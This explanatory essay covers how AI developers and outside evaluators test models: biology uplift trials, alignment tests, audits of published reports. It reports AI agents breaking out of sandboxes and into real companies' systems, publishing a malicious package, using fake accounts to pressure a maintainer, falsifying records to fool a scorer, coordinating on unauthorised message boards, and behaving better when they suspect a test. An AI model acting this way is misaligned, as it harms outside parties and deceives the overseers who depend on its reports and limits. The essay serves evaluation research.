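Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes a test that may have understated the model's ability. On a set of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected that some of the gap arose because it had tuned its prompts mainly for the older model. Better prompts probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, because Anthropic had decided beforehand that a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability being tested. They could have changed it if the threshold had been 0.4.

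METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment may well be right, but the 38 tasks alone did not establish it. METR based it partly on past trends, mistakes it saw the model make, and a little extra information from Anthropic.

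A high score on a narrow test is a good reason to run a more realistic one. It does not show that the model could cause real-world harm, because an attacker also needs materials, a place to work, practical skill and persistence. A laboratory trial can show how much some of these matter.

### A trial with 153 novices

In an uplift trial, the experimenters randomly assign participants to work with or without a model's help, so that skill and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. The control group should have whatever an attacker would otherwise use, usually the internet, because otherwise the measured uplift would include help that a search engine could have given. The experimenters also choose the outcome measure in advance, and ideally the scorers don't know which participants had the model. The result is the difference between the groups, with an uncertainty interval.

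*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Everyone worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

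The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models managed it, as did five without:

risk ratio = (4/77) / (5/76) = 5.2% / 6.6% = 0.79

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the model cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the other group would succeed. Because so few participants succeeded, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Such a doubling would raise the control group's success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

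The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- The language-model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.
- A larger share of that group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks.
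- A statistical model that pooled the tasks put the effect on a typical task at 1.42 times the success rate, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

Each of these results needs some caution. The second cell-culture figure excludes people who dropped out after random assignment, so the groups may no longer be comparable. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because someone who fails an early step usually fails the later ones too. The researchers decided to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished. Together the results make some uplift more likely than none, but they don't establish how much.

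The trial does show that quiz scores overstated how much these models helped novices in a laboratory. The researchers chose models with strong results on biology benchmarks and provided them without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Yet the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Participants with and without model access both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

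A developer can't use this result to show that a model released in late 2026 is safe. Participants mostly had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, which developers have since replaced several times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Their trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and made some tasks easier than the real ones, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not.

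### Trials of plans and computer tasks

Two earlier, smaller laboratory studies did not settle the question. In a 2024 Anthropic trial, eight participants did basic laboratory work, some of them with help from a version of Claude. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared OpenAI's o1 plus the internet with the internet alone, but was too small to produce a statistically significant result. A trial can reveal little about uplift if nearly all participants succeed, as in Anthropic's, or nearly all fail, as in Hong and colleagues'. Developers should therefore run a small pilot first to find tasks that the control group completes some of the time.

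Trials on paper and on computers have found much larger effects. For the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans. The control group, with basic internet resources, averaged 25%. People using Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

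Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times would create significant additional risk. The result of 2.53 was below the lower figure, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to rule out the danger. The small sample supports that conclusion, because the true uplift could be above 2.8. Anthropic gives each average as plus or minus 13 points. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is a standard error or a confidence interval, the range is wider.

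No model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone who had the model would have given only a fourfold uplift. Developers who set a threshold as a ratio should check that the control group's likely score is low enough to make the threshold reachable.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with language models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models.

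This result doesn't contradict the laboratory trial, since answering a question about a procedure is different from carrying it out. But this study had a weaker design. Ten participants answered most of the written questions, alternating between having the models and not having them, and a few participants found some of the questions online. The models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. An uplift trial with untrained users can therefore underestimate what a more skilled user would get from the same model, so developers should publish the model's own score next to the human ones.

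Developers have seldom reported trials like these. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found only one trial among seven leading companies, by Anthropic. Anthropic has run more since, including a trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison shows that the newer model helps more than the older one, but measuring uplift also requires the figure for people who had neither model.

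### From mixed results to a verdict

Different tests of the same model usually point in different directions. These are some of the biology results for Claude Opus 4:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above, but so was the previous model |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
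| Simulated virology, task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% (best of five attempts) |
| Simulated virology, task 2 | The same | 72% (with five attempts) |
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times acceptable, 5 times significant | 2.53 times |

Averaging these results would be meaningless because the tests measure different abilities. Anthropic instead considered whether the evidence as a whole could rule out the model giving serious help to people with basic scientific training. It couldn't, so Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Treating a doubtful case as a dangerous one makes sense when the possible harm is so large.

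Anthropic decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's rule called for more evaluation. Its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times, and outside experts found it about as capable as its predecessor. But the people in the planning trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic said was probably less capable than the one it released. Anthropic planned further tests and did not expect them to change the decision.

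Anthropic has since moved away from strict thresholds. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall judgment of risk. It also reworded CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns novel weapons. CB-2 used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new wording. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how the threshold is worded as well as on the test results.

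In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the evidence from the system card. Participants used the model to work on one of two research scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders scored their reports. No report written with any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

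Other results showed a clear increase in ability. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Both figures are opinions about what would have happened without the model, which a control group would have measured. Participants are not very reliable judges of this. Over the weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people without language models became more confident that the models would have helped, while people who had them became less confident that they did.

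Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the verdict. But he complained that Anthropic hadn't said what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each time the developer decides the increase is too small to matter. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that have held these models back.

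The low feasibility scores are somewhat reassuring on this point, because the participants included experts who could correct the model's mistakes of judgment, and even their reports scored no higher than 3. The scores are much weaker evidence about the next model. If they are low mainly because the model has poor judgment, a model with better judgment could jump straight from 3 to 8. Anthropic could partly answer Mowshowitz by stating, before it tests the next model, which feasibility score would change its verdict.

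### What to publish and what to withhold

Most of what readers need to judge a capability test is of little use to an attacker. Hong and colleagues published their methods, counts and intervals after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had considered the risks and approved publication. A developer can usually do the same. Besides the details that STREAM requires for benchmarks, it should report:

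- what the control group could use, and how much time each group had;
- the number of participants, their backgrounds, how it assigned them to groups and how many dropped out;
- the main outcome, and when it chose it;
- the result for each group, the size of the effect with its interval, and the smallest effect the trial was likely to detect.

The developer can withhold test questions and answers, transcripts, and any account of which steps the model helped with or got wrong. An attacker could use a list of the remaining obstacles to decide what to work on. Anthropic did not publish some of its thresholds and results for Opus 4, but it shared its complete assessment with its outside testing partners. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Claude on nuclear weapons and gives even Anthropic only general results and guidance.

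SecureBio also gives developers only summary figures from its private tests, not the answers, so that they can't tune their models to particular questions.

STREAM calls for an independent party to vouch for withheld details. That party is most useful when it can publish its own conclusions, including unfavorable ones. Anthropic once gave METR unpublished material to support the claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Readers could not see the unpublished material, but they learned that a reviewer who had seen it was not persuaded.

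## Alignment tests and evidence from real incidents

Alignment tests, unlike dangerous-capability tests, measure what a model does when a harmful action would help it finish a task but nobody has asked for harm. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, so researchers can now compare earlier alignment test results with the models' behaviour in those incidents.

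### A staged opportunity

The tester gives the model a job and an opportunity to do it improperly. For example, the job may be impossible within the rules, while a nearby file contains a password the model isn't permitted to use. The tester runs the test many times. A grader, usually another AI model, reads the record of each run and decides whether the model took the forbidden step. The result is the share of runs in which it did.

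Anthropic automates most of its alignment testing. An investigator model plays the user and makes up the tools' replies, and a judge model scores the tested model on about 30 kinds of behavior. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios (*Automated Behavioral Audit*). With about two sessions per scenario, such an audit covers many situations but can't show how often the model would misbehave in any one of them.

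In November 2026, Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Help Net Security reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is too large to be due to chance in any test of reasonable size. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is not evidence of a real difference by itself, since a tester would need over 100,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of confirming it.

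Nor is 3.1% a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in use. That depends on how often real work offers a similar opportunity:

expected cases = sessions × share of sessions with an opportunity × rate of taking it

Suppose people run ten million sessions a day and one in 100,000 gives the model an opportunity to misbehave. A model that misbehaves in 3.1% of those sessions would do so about three times a day. If one session in 1,000 gave it an opportunity, it would misbehave about 310 times a day. An alignment test estimates only how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, and developers rarely know how often opportunities arise.

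*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports mixed results. The two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. For most businesses, these omissions matter more than a sandbox escape because missing files are common. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. A company that builds on either model without those instructions should plan for the higher rate.

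### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave well in a staged situation because it has noticed the staging. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models.

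A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic tried to measure how often models act on it by examining their internal activity. In 43% of audit sessions with Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test recognition to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changed the model's behavior. The model might have behaved better or worse because it suspected a test, and readers need to know which and by how much.

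Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated on most of the planted shortcuts in a wider benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap.

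When models can recognise tests, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad results do. Suppose a well-behaved model passes 99% of runs, while a badly behaved model passes every run in which it recognises the test and 30% of the rest. If the badly behaved model recognises the test in 90% of runs, it will pass 93% of all runs (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3), nearly as many as the well-behaved model.

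| Result of one run | Bad model never recognises the test | Bad model recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Favors "well-behaved" by 99/30, or 3.3 to 1 | Favors "well-behaved" by 99/93, or 1.06 to 1 |
| Failure | Favors "badly behaved" by 70/1, or 70 to 1 | Favors "badly behaved" by 7/1, or 7 to 1 |

When a model can recognize that it is being tested, a failure is still useful evidence, but a pass provides almost none, and more passes add little. Ten independent passes then favor the well-behaved model by less than 2 to 1, compared with more than 100,000 to 1 if the tests went unrecognized.

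Developers have several ways to address the problem of models recognizing tests. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic looks inside the model for unspoken signs of test recognition and studies the effect of suppressing them. If misbehavior stays rare when these signs are suppressed, a good test result is much more convincing, provided that the researchers found the right signals and didn't disturb anything else. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic also asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Test recognition would be harmless if the model did this, but Anthropic would still have to show that it does.

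OpenAI replies that, besides using fixed tests, it monitors models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehavior. This seems the strongest reply, because a model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test. But some of this evidence arrives only after the model has started doing real work.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

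That is reassuring, but less so than the figure of 481 million might make it seem. A search that missed 30% of such incidents would still have about a one-in-four chance of finding all four known ones (0.7^4), and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

The incidents had a common cause, a misconfiguration that gave models internet access during exercises built by an outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and its instructions stated that it had no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

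When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

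The new explanation rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them:

- Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own, and they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions.
- At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, stronger evidence of a real target raised the share of reruns in which it acknowledged that possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time either way.
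- An unambiguous statement that the target was on the live internet stopped the original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. It engaged the target in 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when Anthropic added evidence that the business was real. The rate fell to 23% with a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero with an explicit instruction from the operator. Training Opus 4.7 to recognise real systems would therefore have helped little, because it needed to check whether it had permission.

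A third model, used only for research inside Anthropic, stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July statement that this was the behavior it most wanted to see, and its warning that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was wise, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, the model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

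Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Its readings of the models' internal activity gave only weak evidence about whether Mythos 5 was misreading the situation or making excuses, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

### Why the tests before release missed it

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated its behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of almost all earlier Claude models. Anthropic had trained two versions and given only one of them practice on tasks that were impossible to complete properly, rewarding it for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found that version much more usable. Anthropic released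 it and now considers leaving out the practice tasks a mistake.

Anthropic's tests had also never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of reality and no permitted solution. After the incidents it built one. It also built tests in which a model can finish an ordinary programming job only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
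|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A single alignment score would hide several details of these results. The hacking exercise separates Mythos 5 from Opus 4.8 very clearly, although pre-release tests had rated them about equal. The two columns also give different pictures of Mythos 5.1, which never tried to leave the sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher on the company's own chart.

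Anthropic also staged a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A zero can mean that the models behave well or that the test is too hard to fail. To help distinguish the two, Anthropic tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating, and that model attacked in 38% of runs. This makes the zeros stronger evidence that the production models behave well, although those models may have recognised the simulation.

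One objection to the bad results is that the model might have behaved better if it had believed the systems and people in the tests were real. In every hacking run with a severely harmful action, it had correctly stated that the systems or the people were fake. Anthropic takes this objection seriously and warns against reading the percentages literally, particularly because its investigator model tries to provoke misbehavior.

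The UK institute's experience answers this objection well. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how, during a test in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way on the real internet, so a model's correct guess that it is in a simulation is a weak reason to discount its bad behavior there.

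XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models' better results come from improved training or test recognition. Anthropic has some evidence for training. A copy of Mythos 5 that practised on more of the impossible tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But that test was also a simulation, so it can't rule out test recognition.

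### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI let outsiders examine its incident while its own investigation was still under way. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had access to about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

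The account of the motive changed here too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early explanation, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. Within hours, the agents found another way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They attacked a real company partly to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on.

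The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help one another. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. However, some falsified records to mislead the scorer. At least 96 of the records contained false entries. These were all small, obvious tests, but METR couldn't rule out having missed subtler ones.

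METR's conclusions have other limits. Almost all its data came from 7–13 July, though agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and what the agents might have done in other circumstances.

There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* pointed out that this method would fail if models were colluding. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but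 wasn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had.

### What to report about tests and incidents

A tester can repeat an alignment test, change one detail at a time and run it on several models. An incident happens once, but the harm is real, and it can reveal a situation that no tester had imagined. Even these incidents differed from ordinary use, because the models had instructions to hack something and ran without the safeguards that public versions have. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

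Incident counts are also a poor way to compare companies. A developer that searches 481 million records will probably find more incidents than a developer that searches none, so the second may look safer. A system card that reports no incidents is informative only if the developer explains how it looked for them.

For an alignment test, a system card should give the usual details of version, safeguards, number of runs and uncertainty, and also state:

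- the situation, what counted as misbehavior, and whether the model could have finished the job properly;
- a separate rate for each kind of scenario;
- how often the model suspected a test, and how its behavior changed when the developer made the test more obvious or suppressed the suspicion;
- whether any model, including one trained to misbehave, has failed the test.

For incidents, whatever the law requires the developer to tell officials, the card should state:

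- which records the developer searched, over what period and by what method, and how many known or planted cases the search caught;
- what the model did, which version it was, which safeguards were off and who suffered harm;
- the likely motive, the evidence for it, the explanations the developer could not exclude, and any change from its earlier account;
- whether the tests before release had covered a similar situation, and how current models do in a reconstruction;
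- who investigated, and what they could not examine.

A developer often learns of an incident months after publishing the model's system card. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, and the company found the record of it in August. Anthropic has said it is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior beyond what their system cards contain, with criteria for what to report and when.

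## What audits of published reports found, and what outside evaluators add

Researchers have started auditing published test results and have found that very few include the details readers need. Most results also come from only one organisation each, so readers can't compare them with a second measurement. Outside evaluators can provide one, but their reports often leave out who paid for the work and how much the developer let them see.

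### A hundred thousand results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, through public leaderboards, common testing software and direct contributions. (Despite the similar name, the project is separate from EvalCards, the reporting format.)

A leaderboard usually lists a model, a benchmark and a score. This can mislead, because one benchmark may have several versions, parts and scoring rules. *Evaluation Cards* records up to five levels for each score: the family of related benchmarks, the composite index that published the score (if there was one), the particular benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as algebra) and the metric (the scoring rule). For example, someone might read that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. In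 the full record, that figure is the accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, and it comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A score on the original MATH would not be directly comparable, because the questions are different.

Almost all the records (96.5%) lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For most benchmarks, these settings are only the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, and the maximum length of an answer. Requiring the temperature is slightly unfair because some reasoning models don't let users change it, but 95.6% of records lack the maximum length. For the 180 combinations of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

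Documentation of the benchmarks looks even thinner. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the project's list, or three of 28 fields. But much of that information comes from a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, where only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a match. The software therefore probably had no description to read for the median benchmark, even if its designers had written a good one.

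In 98.2% of cases, only one party had reported a model's result on a benchmark. Different organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 groups of results, and their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them (51.9%). These groups are a tiny part of the collection, so the figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable. Among all combinations of model and benchmark with more than one source, only 7.2% had a gap that large.

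The 5% threshold is also crude, because it is the same for every test and ignores sampling error. If a model got 24 of 30 questions right in one run and 26 in another, the difference would exceed the threshold, though chance could easily explain it. The difference between scores of 95% and 99% falls below the threshold, even though a score of 95% means five times as many errors.

*Evaluation Cards* covers only public sources in forms its software can process, so the record may show the temperature as missing even if a developer gave it in an appendix to a system card or told a regulator in confidence. But 96.5% is so high that even a large correction would leave most results impossible to rerun from the public record.

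### Whether reporting is getting worse

An earlier study by Liang and colleagues (2024) looked only at model cards, analysing about 32,000 on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least, even though the model card's inventors had wanted it to show where a model fails. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of 26 cards for models that can write code, found that developers' disclosures about their data were similarly uneven, covering governance fairly well but largely neglecting social and labour questions.

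*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. The average score was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024.

That comparison exaggerates the decline. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025, making several stricter, and added four companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half the fall.

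Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still one of the highest scorers. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report to the index fell from 74% to 30%. Wan and colleagues also found that companies publish many test results but little about how they ran the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that a model saw the questions during training.

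In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared how thoroughly developers and outsiders report evaluations on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. They scored 186 release reports from developers and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

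Part of this gap comes from the method. A developer's report scored 0 on every topic it omitted, whereas an outside study was included because it had tested something on the list. The researchers also included only peer-reviewed outside papers, so they compared some of the better outside work with everything the developers had published.

Changes over time within one company are better evidence. Meta's reports on OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 got full marks for their coverage of bias, but its Llama 4 report mentioned the subject only vaguely. That report still got full marks for environmental impact, and developers' average score for bias rose in the last quarter of the study.

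Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One said of bias: "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." The same person said companies often run such tests only when doing so helps sell the product, affects business figures or satisfies a regulator. If that is typical, better templates will not do much on their own, because developers already know what they are leaving out.

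A later version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, with 248 outside sources, also concluded that developers report less than outsiders. It shares three lead authors with *Evaluation Cards*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Publishing only the best score

A developer can report a test in full and still mislead readers by leaving out other tests it ran. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

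*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten over about three months.

The best score among many variants is partly luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four models from other companies or teams ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not unusual. But a company that could hide the lower score would have gained 17 points without improving its model.

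The bias clearly raises scores, and the gain grows with the number of versions, but its size is uncertain. Singh and colleagues' simulations give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and another developer could repeat the experiment with identical copies, so readers don't have to trust the researchers' motives.

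Choosing the best of several versions is normal in product development, and users benefit if that version really is better. The mistake is publishing the score used to make the choice, because luck helps determine which version scores highest. A fresh set of votes on the chosen version would remove most of that luck. Singh and colleagues go further. They want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions to perhaps three at a time.

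System cards can have the same problem, and outsiders are less likely to notice it. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on which its new model is no better than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one test shows an improvement is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A card that reported only that test would contain no false statement. This can also happen with a single alignment test if the developer tries five versions of the scenario and publishes the one in which the model misbehaved least.

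### Preregistration

The usual remedy in science is preregistration, which medical journals have long required for clinical trials. Before collecting results, the researcher files a dated plan for what the study will measure and how. Readers can then compare the published study with the plan and see whether anything was left out.

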